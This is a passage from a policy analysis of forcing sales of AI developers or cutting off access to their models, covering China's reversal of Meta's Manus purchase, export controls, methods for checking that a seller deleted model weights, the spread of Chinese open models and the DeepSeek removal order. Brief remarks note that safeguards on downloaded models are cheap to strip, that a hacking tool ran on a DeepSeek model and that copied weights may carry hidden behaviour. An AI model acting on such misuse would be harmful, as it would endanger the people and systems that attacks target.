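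HieFo can't simply return the business to the company that sold it, either. EMCORE's *A Brief Update Regarding Recent Headlines* explains that another company, Velocity One, bought EMCORE in February 2025, almost a year after the chip sale. HieFo therefore needs a willing buyer that CFIUS will accept. Its engineers had worked with the technology for 20 months by the date of the order, and they will still know how to make the chips after deleting the files. Researchers who had spent 20 months learning how an AI laboratory trains its models would also keep that knowledge.

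## Whether the developer's home government can block or reverse a sale

Jupiter's operations director told the court that Suirui didn't expect Beijing to approve a sale to an American company. Chinese officials can block such a sale by refusing to let technology leave the country. They have also reversed a completed one. In 2026 they made Meta give up Manus after the deal had closed, even though Manus had left China before Meta bought it.

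### How Manus left China

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, in China in 2022. The company began with a browser extension that put several AI models in one place, then turned to agents in 2024, according to Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026). It launched the Manus agent in March 2025. A month later, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued the company at about $500 million. The Information reported that some rival investors called the deal a national security risk because Manus came from Beijing.

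In July 2025 Manus shut its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. As Crellin explains, the move got around both American limits on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on moving intellectual property and capital abroad.

Meta announced its purchase of Manus on December 29. It promised that Manus would stop operating in China and have "no continuing Chinese ownership interests", according to Fortune's *Meta claims 'no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI'* (2025). That promise would have reassured Washington, but it also made clear to Beijing that a company built by Chinese engineers was leaving China permanently.

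### The order and its legal basis

China's commerce ministry responded within two weeks. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that on January 8, 2026, ministry spokesperson He Yadong said officials would check the deal against laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. In March, the authorities summoned Xiao and another founder, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for questioning and barred them from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *Meta has cut Manus off from its internal systems* (2026).

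On April 27, the NDRC published a one-sentence decision that prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to "withdraw the acquisition transaction". Meta said the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law".

The NDRC gave no reasons, so lawyers have had to infer the legal basis. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) notes that the decision came from the office that runs the foreign investment security review, which suggests that officials relied on those rules. Export controls and data transfer rules don't let officials reverse a change of ownership. Competition law might have, but regulators would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish their reasoning. The Next Web reports that the NDRC found breaches of investment and technology export rules, but the sentence the NDRC published contains no such findings.

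It isn't obvious that the investment rules applied, because they cover foreign investment in China, and Manus had moved its parent company to Singapore and closed its Chinese offices five months before the sale. The NDRC never explained why the rules still applied. Beijing had strong leverage over the company anyway, because it could keep Xiao and Ji from leaving China and no court in Singapore or California could have overruled it.

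### How Meta and Manus separated

Chinese officials reportedly gave Meta several weeks to restore Manus's Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from its own systems, with possible penalties if it failed. The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal. By then Manus staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices.

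Meta began unwinding the Manus deal at the beginning of June by shutting Manus staff out of its data systems and stopping its own employees from using Manus for internal projects. A memo told employees to move existing projects onto Meta's systems and start nothing new on Manus, according to News Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Customers were less affected, and in June they could still connect Manus to Instagram, Meta's advertising service and Gmail.

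There is much less public evidence about the technology Meta had already absorbed. eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Meta had built Manus's agent technology into products including Instagram. Neither company appears to have said publicly whether Meta removed it or how Chinese officials would have checked.

Meta also needed a buyer. In May, Manus's three founders were discussing raising about $1 billion from outside investors, and perhaps adding their own money, to match the $2 billion Meta had paid. By mid-June, Manus's early Chinese investors were planning to buy the company at that price, according to Reuters' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*. In August, Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reported that they had done so, citing a person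 close to Manus.

Last, on August 23 and 24, Manus deleted the data that certain users had generated since Meta's purchase. Users who had made a backup could restore their data from August 25, which means that much of what was deleted may have been gone for only two days. Manus attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", which it didn't name, and said that it would keep storing data in the United States and Singapore. The deletion is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing wanted done with user records.

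Manus declared itself independent on September 1, 127 days after the order. But Suirui still owned Jupiter more than a year after President Trump ordered it to sell. China had advantages that the United States would struggle to copy. Two of Manus's founders couldn't leave China, and a group of willing buyers knew the company and had just been paid for it. Meta also had a reason to cooperate, because it earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers.

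### What Meta couldn't give back

A true reversal would have returned the shares to the old investors and the money to Meta. But The Information reported that Benchmark had already passed its proceeds on to its own investors. Frank Aquila, a mergers lawyer, said that Meta would find it difficult to recover the money and called unwinding a closed deal "almost impossible".

The parties got around this by treating the reversal as a new sale. Tencent, HSG, ZhenFund and other investors paid Meta $2 billion. Benchmark took no part and did not have to return anything. Meta got back roughly what it had paid for Manus but lost the benefit of its growth. Reuters reported that Manus's annualised revenue had risen under Meta from $100 million to between $400 million and $500 million. In October Manus raised more than $500 million at a reported valuation of $4 billion. Even if that valuation includes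 the new money, Manus was worth about $1.5 billion more before that investment than Meta received for it.

Know-how was harder to deal with than money. Meta's engineers had about five months with Manus's tools and staff before the June cut-off. According to Deutscher, Meta has since stepped up its own work on agents and released an app called Muse. Nothing public shows that Muse uses Manus's ideas, and Meta was working on agents before the purchase. But Meta can't delete what its engineers remember, such as a former colleague's idea about how an agent should plan its work. Manus's staff, who now work for a company partly owned by Tencent, one of Meta's competitors, also remember what they saw at Meta.

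### No large model to return

Manus didn't train the large models behind its agents. Besides the Western models that Crellin mentions, early versions used Alibaba's Qwen, and Ji said in 2025 that Manus had further trained some Qwen models. The versions Manus trained would be derivative models, but anyone can download the original Qwen models.

Manus mostly owned the software around the model. This software interprets the user's request, splits the task into steps, calls other programs and stores earlier results. It can make a large difference. Manus says the version it released in October uses 23.2 percent fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes, on some tasks.

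The Manus case shows that a government can make an owner give up an AI company's staff, code and customers within months, but not that it could recover the weights of a large unpublished model. If Manus had trained one, Meta could have copied it onto servers in the United States on the first day, and Chinese officials would have had no reliable way to find every copy.

### Who owns Manus now

Before Meta's purchase, Manus's largest shareholder was American. Caixin's source says Tencent became the largest shareholder by acquiring Benchmark's former stake. The October funding round may have changed that. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). None of these investors has published the size of its stake. Manus has also considered becoming a joint venture incorporated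 in China to prepare for a stock market listing in Hong Kong.

China's rules call for restoring the earlier situation, but the parties left the company more Chinese than it had been. If Manus's owners in China together hold 20 percent or more, which seems likely, the company meets PAFACA's ownership test. The US government could one day try to undo the result of the Chinese order with an order of its own.

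In response, other startups founded in China dropped plans to move abroad to seek foreign investment or partnerships, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. If they stay in China, fewer Chinese AI companies will be easy to reach under American investment law.

### How export controls give China a veto

China can use export controls to keep the valuable technology from leaving in a sale, so it doesn't need to reverse the sale itself. It keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. If a technology needs a licence, the exporter must get permission in principle from the commerce authorities before it begins substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer. After signing a contract, it must apply again for the licence itself. Officials can therefore stop a sale either before those negotiations begin or after the contract is signed.

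In August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business, China added "personalized information push services" based on data analysis to its list of restricted exports, a description that fits TikTok's recommendation algorithm. ByteDance said it would follow the new rules, and from then on it could not lawfully transfer the algorithm to an American buyer without Beijing's approval. Licensing the algorithm also required approval, because a licence counts as an export.

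China used this power openly. In March 2023 its commerce ministry said it would firmly oppose a forced sale of TikTok and that any sale would need export approval. A deal was close in April 2025, but it stalled when Trump announced high tariffs on Chinese goods and ByteDance told the White House that Beijing would no longer approve it. That September, during trade talks in Madrid, Chinese officials agreed to a framework that left ByteDance owning the algorithm. Beijing could now trade its approval for concessions on matters unrelated to TikTok.

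Chinese lawyers have interpreted the same catalogue entry to cover AI agents. According to an AI-generated summary published with Caixin's April story, Jason Jia of the Zhong Lun law firm thought the restrictions covered Manus's methods for learning users' preferences. Zhan Kai of Yuanda Partners said Manus's planning and memory software might be covered too, even though the company had no large model of its own, and that moving the code to Singapore could have required approval. Zhou also warns that companies may need permission before sending AI models, source code or training methods abroad.

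On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed a clearer rule by publishing a draft list of controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad, but would not cover giving foreigners access to a model through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the list was still a draft in early December, but that companies must meanwhile register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

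Suppose the list takes effect as drafted and DeepSeek agrees to sell its business to an American company. The table shows which parts of the sale would need Beijing's approval.

| What DeepSeek would hand over | Would it need Chinese approval? |
|---|---|
| Weights it has already published | No |
| Unpublished weights and training code | Yes, if they use a listed technology |
| A new model running on the buyer's American servers | Yes, if it is restricted and unpublished |
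| Chat records stored in China | Possibly, under the data transfer rules |
| Its name and its American customers | Probably not under the technology rules |
| Shares in the Chinese company | The NDRC could review the purchase |

The buyer would mainly be paying for DeepSeek's next model and the means of making the one after that. Beijing could withhold both, and the exemption wouldn't prevent it.

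The exemption protects only what is already public, so the draft could also affect future open-weight models. Open-source exports would get simpler licensing, but a developer may still need a licence before it publishes a restricted model. If American users come to depend on Chinese releases, Beijing could slow or stop those releases without changing who owns the developer.

### How China retaliated over Nexperia

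A home government can also punish a country that interferes with an owner. Nexperia, a chip maker headquartered in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in huge numbers.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods that let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year. The government had never used the law before. He cited serious management failures and a risk that technology and production capacity would leave Europe. Nobody had ordered Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, to sell anything, but days later a court in Amsterdam, acting on a request from Nexperia's own managers, suspended Wingtech's founder as Nexperia's chief executive and put nearly all of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator.

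China's commerce ministry responded on October 4 by banning exports of finished chips from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia made most of its chips in Europe but sent about 70 percent of them to China for packaging, the last stage of production, so the ban stopped most of its supply. Carmakers warned of shutdowns within weeks, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico. China began to allow some exports in November, after Trump and Xi met. Karremans suspended his order on November 19. The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the judges opened a formal investigation into how the company had been run.

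Within seven weeks, Beijing persuaded a government to suspend a measure milder than a forced sale. The victory was partial, since Wingtech didn't get control back.

Cutting off DeepSeek's models would give Beijing little leverage, because customers could keep using the copies they had downloaded or switch to another developer. China would probably retaliate through a different industry. It dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used to make magnets for electric motors and weapons, and it has restricted their export in earlier disputes with the United States. American officials considering a forced sale would have to weigh the risk of a magnet shortage.

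### When a sale needs two governments' consent

A government can force a sale without help from the developer's home country if everything the buyer needs to run the business is already outside that country. Beijing Shiji could sell StayNTouch because the hotel software company was American, with its staff and customers in the United States. An American AI laboratory bought by a Chinese company would be in a similar position if its models and researchers were still in the United States. Beijing could still press the Chinese owner not to sign, as Suirui apparently feared, but a court could appoint a receiver to complete the sale.

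A sale needs the home government's consent if the new owner would depend on engineers, unpublished models or later versions that are still in the home country. By that test, selling DeepSeek or Moonshot to an American buyer would need Beijing's approval. Selling only either company's American business would also need approval, unless the buyer was willing to rely on published weights alone.

The American and Chinese governments would then want opposite things from the buyer. PAFACA requires a buyer free of Chinese control, while Beijing undid the Manus deal because the buyer was American. In the TikTok deal, they compromised by giving investors the American business and leaving the algorithm with ByteDance. A similar split would be harder with an AI developer because the model is most of what there is to buy. A divest-or-ban statute aimed at a Chinese developer would probably end in a ban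 unless the President let the seller keep the model and license it to the buyer, as Trump did with TikTok's algorithm.

The United States could refuse in the same way if a foreign government tried to make an American developer sell. Its June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed how quickly the Commerce Department can restrict foreigners' access to a model. CFIUS might also have been able to review the investors who bought Manus back from Meta, if Manus had a business in the United States.

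## What a forced sale changes once weights have been copied

If both governments consent and the sale closes, the buyer owns the developer's weights, but the seller may still have a copy. Weights are a file, and transferring ownership of a file doesn't delete existing copies.

The files are large but easy to move. The biggest open model that a Chinese laboratory released in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, or weights, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). At one byte per parameter, that model takes up 2.78 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit data centre connection could send it abroad in about 37 minutes. Even the 90-day deadline that Ralls and ByteDance received would leave ample time for such a transfer.

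An owner who wanted to spoil the sale could publish the unreleased weights before it closed. The buyer would then be paying for files that anyone could download. To prevent this, the divestiture order would have to bar copying and publication from its first day.

### Checking that the seller deleted its copy

The Jupiter order relies on the seller's own certificate and a possible audit. Auditors of an AI developer could also use several technical methods, but each has a gap.

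Auditors could search the seller's machines for copies of the weights by comparing file hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from the entire contents of a file. This finds copies that the seller hasn't altered. But slightly changing a single weight or encrypting the file produces a different hash, so a seller could disguise a copy in minutes.

Transfer logs are more useful if someone other than the seller keeps them. A cloud provider's records might show that three terabytes left the developer's storage one night, but not what a technician copied onto a drive in the developer's own building. The cloud provider may also have already deleted its logs from before the divestiture order.

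To prove that a machine no longer holds the weights, an inspector can fill all its storage with random data and read the data back. If every bit comes back, there was no room left for anything else. This works only on machines the inspector knows about.

Encryption offers better protection, but the developer has to set it up before the dispute. If the developer stores the weights only in encrypted form and keeps the key in tamper-resistant hardware, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy useless, including copies that auditors never find. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Some chips protect them even then, but on ordinary machines an administrator could have taken a readable copy at any time.

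The buyer could also check whether the seller is using a copy. Before the sale, engineers could train the model to give odd answers to a few secret prompts, which the buyer could later try on the seller's products. Further training can weaken these responses, and the buyer can't send prompts to a model that runs only inside a military building.

These methods might catch a seller that kept a copy, but they can't prove that a seller didn't. A government therefore has to consider how much damage a secret copy would do. A seller that loses its researchers and computing contracts could still run and adapt the old model, but would struggle to build a competitive successor. But if the government is worried about a foreign army getting this particular model, a single copy is enough for that to happen.

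### Four states of the weights

Copying the weights changes who else holds them after a forced sale, but much of what a developer owns would pass to the buyer whether or not the weights had been copied. The buyer would get the hosted service, the name and, if the cloud companies accepted the new customer, the computing contracts. It would get the staff only if they wanted to stay. The seller could secretly keep copies of the training code, training data and user records, since these are files like the weights.

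| Weights | What the sale moves | What the seller could keep | What others still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept secret | The only authorised copies | A hidden copy | Saved answers, which a rival may have used for distillation |
| Licensed to customers | The developer's copies and the licence contracts | A hidden copy, or a lawful one if it is also a customer | Customers' copies, while their contracts last |
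| Stolen | The developer's copies and the right to sue the thief | A hidden copy | The thief's copy and any that the thief passed on |
| Published | Rights under the licence, and any unpublished models | The published files, which it can download again | Every downloaded copy and every derivative model |

A forced sale has the most effect when the weights are secret. If a Chinese company had to sell an American laboratory with a closed model, the buyer would get a model that nobody else could lawfully use. The buyer could decide who had access to it, repair its flaws or shut it down.

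Licensed copies of the weights remain partly under the new owner's control after a sale. Suppose a bank runs a licensed copy in its own data centre. If the buyer acquires the whole company that developed the model, the licence normally remains in force, so the buyer can enforce its limits and decide whether to supply updates. But the divestiture order has to deal with any licence the seller holds. Otherwise, a Chinese parent company with a contract to use its American laboratory's models could openly keep a copy.

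Theft is harder to plan for because officials may not know about it. They could force a sale believing the weights were secret when a foreign intelligence service already had them. The new owner could sue, but the thief probably wouldn't obey the court. If the thief is the state that the sale was meant to keep out, the sale can protect only user records and models the developer hasn't built yet.

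### Why published weights escape an order

A forced sale binds the owner, but someone running a published model may have no dealings with the owner. Copies are available on public sites and through torrents, which let people share files directly with each other. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* explains that a company can run the model on machines with no internet connection, where regulators can't easily see which model it uses.

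IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes a Chinese military project that required four domestic developers' models to work without any internet connection. Selling all four developers to American buyers would not remove the models from the military's machines.

The new owner usually can't withdraw permission to use the files either. More than 80 percent of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters on Hugging Face have fairly permissive licences, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (2026). That licence lets people use, change and sell copies, and has no clause for withdrawing permission. Under the Apache licence, another common choice, the copyright permission is explicitly irrevocable.

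It isn't settled whether copyright covers weights. If it doesn't, a licence could bind only people who agreed to it, and a new owner would have even less power over everyone else.

Stricter licences give the buyer more leverage. A new owner of Moonshot could refuse to sign the separate agreement that large resellers of Kimi K3 need, or demand security measures in return for signing. That might influence a big American cloud company, but it would have little effect on a criminal group or a foreign army.

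Derivative models make the problem worse because people often can't tell where a model came from. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base, according to IANS. Federal agencies trying to follow the order against DeepSeek have the same difficulty, since they must recognise products built on DeepSeek's technology before they can remove them.

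If one model was distilled from another, comparing their files might not reveal the connection, because their weights can be entirely different. Investigators would need records of how the distilled model's developer collected its training data.

Removing a downloaded model's safeguards is also cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost for Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A careful new owner could build better safeguards into the next model, but couldn't restore them in copies that other people had altered.

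The committee's report also describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A new owner of DeepSeek could have cut the attacker off only if the tool was calling DeepSeek's own servers.

### How far Chinese open models have spread

Alibaba's Qwen is the most widely copied family of open models. Hugging Face reported in August that people had downloaded Qwen models from its site about 2.045 billion times in 2026, compared with 418 million times for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. These figures come from *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), on the website of CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body.

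Sources disagree about the period covered by another widely quoted figure, 3 billion Qwen downloads. Fortune (2026) reported that Qwen reached it within six months, while CCPIT describes it as Qwen's all-time total across all platforms. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads.

Derivatives have also multiplied. Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 models based on Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. By the end of November there were more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Fortune reported that Alibaba claims over 300,000.

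Most of these copies and derivatives probably matter very little. 华尔街见闻 reports that, across all of Hugging Face, 85.6 percent of models have had fewer than 200 downloads, and 1.5 percent of models account for 99.2 percent of downloads. Models with under a billion parameters make up 83 percent of downloads where the size is known, while those with over 100 billion make up 1 percent. Automated systems may also download the same file repeatedly. There are too many copies for anyone to collect them all, but the download totals greatly overstate how many people run a powerful Chinese model.

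Usage figures are more informative. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. That sample leaves out companies that run models on their own machines, and it probably over-represents developers who choose models by price.

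Americans also build their own models from Chinese ones. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, though some were only compressed or converted to suit particular chips. Developers in allied countries do this too. South Korean accounts published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August, and 49.3 percent were based on Chinese models. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, attributes these figures to a South Korean think tank.

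The congressional investigation found that some large American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 each to run. According to Tom's Hardware, the chief executive of Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, said publicly that the company cut its AI spending nearly in half while using GLM-5.2 and Kimi.

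Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. If an American company bought Qwen from Alibaba, it would therefore get no contract with Airbnb, no revenue from it and no way to change the models Airbnb uses, so the sale wouldn't affect Airbnb's guests.

### What the new owner would still control

The case for a forced sale is stronger for everything the developer still runs or hasn't yet released. The new owner of a hosted chatbot could move its records out of China, decide who may read them and replace its model. Customers who send requests to the developer's servers would get the replacement without doing anything. A sale could protect their future conversations, but not those the old owner had already copied.

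The new owner would also decide whether to release the next model's weights. Developers sometimes offer a model on their own servers first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) quotes Moonshot's promise to release the full weights by November 4. Before the release, whoever controlled Moonshot could still have kept the weights private. After it, a new owner could only decide about later versions.

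Published models also fall behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its benchmark score. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were 64 days behind when Moonshot released them. By December 3 they were 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed. Without further training, they would be 429 days behind a year after their release.

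Other estimates of the gap are mostly longer:

- The best open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index.
- The lag is two to five months in the Hugging Face report that 凤凰网 summarises.
- The gap is roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, according to *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks.

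The last comparison suggests that public tests overstate how capable open models are, perhaps because their developers train on similar questions. Raschka notes that the closed laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The gap varies widely by task. On one software engineering test, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69 percent of the problems and the leading model solved 74 percent. On a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, 凤凰网 reports.

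People who need the best available model, such as researchers, will soon find an old download inadequate. If the developer's new owner stops publishing weights, these users will have to buy access or find another developer.

Ageing limits the ordinary uses of a copied model much less. A model that summarises support calls well today will still do it well in two years, even if newer models are far more capable. Many people seem content with old models. By August, none of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had been released in 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Users can also keep training an old model on new material.

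The ageing of a copied model is also an unreliable defence against misuse. A model that can build a working cyberattack doesn't lose that ability when a better model appears. Its attacks may succeed less often as companies fix known flaws and improve their defences, but organisations that are slow to update their software would remain exposed.

### A worked hypothetical

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a Chinese developer's own servers handle 30 percent of the use of its models. The other 70 percent runs on published weights that American companies have downloaded. An American company buys the developer, including its research team, and releases a new model six months later.

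On the first day, the new owner controls 30 percent of the model's use. It can protect those customers' new records and correct the service's flaws. But these customers still use a model the old owner trained, so any hidden behaviour is still there. The order has no effect on the other 70 percent of use.

Now suppose that 40 percent of the outside use moves to a newer model when one becomes available. That is 28 percent of the original total, which leaves 42 percent on the old weights. The table shows three possible outcomes, assuming total use stays the same and no hosted customers leave.

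| Where the use is | First day | New model kept closed | New model published | Old team stays in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the new owner's servers | 30% | 44% | 30% | 30% |
| Elsewhere, on the old weights | 70% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Elsewhere, on the new owner's model | 0% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| On other developers' models | 0% | 14% | 0% | 28% |

If the buyer keeps the new model closed, half of those who move become its customers and the other half choose another developer. If the buyer publishes the model, everyone who moves downloads it. The buyer can't see their data or switch off their copies, but they get a model the buyer trained.

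In the last column, the buyer gets only a website, its customers and an ageing model, because the research team refuses to join the buyer or Beijing blocks the export of the team's technology. The team starts a new company in China and publishes the next model there, and the outside users switch to it.

The result depends mainly on how much outside use moves to a newer model and how much of that the buyer wins. If the buyer keeps its model closed, it controls 30 percent of total use plus whatever it wins from the other 70 percent. If 40 percent of outside use moves and the buyer wins half of that, it controls 44 percent of the total. To control more than half of the total while still winning half of the use that moves, the buyer would need at least 58 percent of outside use to move.

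DoorDash's experience suggests that many companies could switch but might not choose the buyer. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, but said it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. It had also downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers, so a company like it could replace one free Chinese model with another. If the buyer won only a tenth of the companies that switched, it would control about 33 percent of the total, barely more than on the first day.

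### When a forced sale is worth the trouble

A forced sale does nothing about harm from copies that other people already hold. Selling Z.ai would not stop a criminal who had downloaded GLM-5.2, nor would selling Qwen's developer remove any backdoor from Airbnb's copy of the model. A sale also achieves very little if the buyer gets only published weights, which it could have downloaded for free.

A forced sale is partly useful when a developer has published its weights but also runs a popular service and has unreleased models, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do. A sale could protect their users' future conversations even if it did nothing about downloaded copies. It would affect their next models only if the buyer got the researchers and the technology, and Beijing could withhold both.

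A forced sale is most useful when the weights are still secret and a court has jurisdiction over the machines that hold them. The best candidate would be an American laboratory with a closed model that a Chinese company had recently acquired. Even if officials cut off the owner's access on the day of the order, they would have to assume that a determined owner had kept a copy of the current model. But if the researchers stayed with the laboratory, the old owner wouldn't get its next model.

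## Whether cutting off access works better than changing the owner

An access order avoids two of the main obstacles to a forced sale, because it needs neither a buyer nor the home government's consent. American officials can use a 2018 purchasing law to remove a product from government systems, or Commerce Department rules to ban its sale to Americans generally. The Entity List instead restricts what a foreign company may buy.

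### Clearing a product out of government systems

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) grew out of a 2017 directive that barred federal agencies from using Kaspersky's antivirus software, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. An interagency council studies a supplier and recommends action. The Homeland Security Secretary can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Defense Secretary for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains. An order can require agencies to stop buying a product, remove installed copies, or both.

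The act allows an order when there is a "supply chain risk", which it defines as the danger that "any person" might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it to spy or disrupt. The supplier doesn't have to be foreign, and under the U.S. Code foreign ownership alone can't justify an order.

A supplier has 30 days to answer the council's recommendation. If it is notified of an order, it has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can hear the case. The judges can overturn an order that is arbitrary or lacks substantial support, though they may rely on classified evidence that the supplier never sees. Suirui had less recourse, since no court can review the President's findings in a CFIUS case. Officials must review each order at least once a year and can cancel it at any time. The law expires at the end of 2033.

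The first order under the act barred the products of Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup software, from intelligence agencies and from contractors' work for those agencies. It took effect on July 11, 2025, but the government didn't publish it until September 18, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

### The DeepSeek order

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order against DeepSeek on July 24, 2026, but the Federal Register did not publish it until October 20. Nvidia, Microsoft and others published their open letter also on July 24, so people publicly debated restricting Chinese models that summer without knowing that a restriction already existed.

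Bot Mutiny, citing the Federal Register notice, reports that civilian agencies had to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates immediately. They also had to remove DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", or ask for an exception within 60 days. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decides on exceptions, and agencies must give a compelling reason, such as mission-critical work. If the 60 days ran from July 24, they ended four weeks before the public notice appeared. The order doesn't cover national security systems, but Congress had already passed a law in December 2025 aimed at DeepSeek's use in intelligence systems.

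Most of Homeland Security's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the state broad access to private companies' systems, and employees' prompts could produce useful intelligence. The department also cited security research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. None of this applies to a product that runs downloaded weights on an American server. The department's only concern about those products was that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". That is a reasonable worry for a government network, where switching to another model is usually easy, but it would be a weak reason to ban everyone from using the models.

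*US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that the order doesn't stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek. Contractors can generally keep using it in their commercial work too. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that FASCSA orders should cover only a contractor's federal work, although the contract clause that applies the orders doesn't define exactly what counts as "use" in that work. An engineering company that used DeepSeek to summarise emails about a government bridge might not know whether it was breaking the rules.

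### How an agency would trace DeepSeek's technology

*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes products built on DeepSeek as a major tracking challenge. Products that connect an agency's computers directly to DeepSeek's servers are the easiest to find, since the agency's network records would show the traffic. If a supplier's server forwards the requests, the agency sees only the supplier's address. If the supplier runs downloaded weights, no traffic goes to DeepSeek at all, and the agency has to ask the supplier which model the product uses.

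Contractors must already check a federal website for new orders at least every three months and make a "reasonable inquiry" if one might affect them. If they find a banned product, they must report it within three business days and explain within another ten how they are dealing with it. But the contract clause defines a reasonable inquiry as a search for information the company already has, and it doesn't require an audit. If a software company buys a chatbot from a subcontractor that never mentions which model it uses, the company could search its files, find no sign of a banned model and truthfully have nothing to report.

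Contractors that rely on these checks can also learn of an order late. If the DeepSeek order first appeared on the website in October, a contractor that had checked the day before might not see it until January 2027, almost six months after Mullin issued it.

An agency that obtained a suspicious model's files could compare its weights with those of DeepSeek's published model. Light further training usually leaves most weights close to their original values, so engineers could see the resemblance if the model had been adapted from DeepSeek's. The comparison wouldn't work for a model that had learned only from DeepSeek's answers.

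It isn't clear how many of those models the order covers. In January 2025, DeepSeek published versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen that it had trained on the answers of its own R1 model. The order presumably covers those versions, because DeepSeek made them. It is less clear whether the order covers a model that an American company trains on R1's answers. Read literally, the phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could even include an accounting program whose programmers had asked DeepSeek for help with the code.

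Cutting off access would be easier if a contract rule required suppliers to name their base model and any models whose outputs they trained on, with penalties for lying. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has already shown that it can change AI contracts without waiting for formal rulemaking. It issued an AI purchasing policy for immediate use on October 1 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

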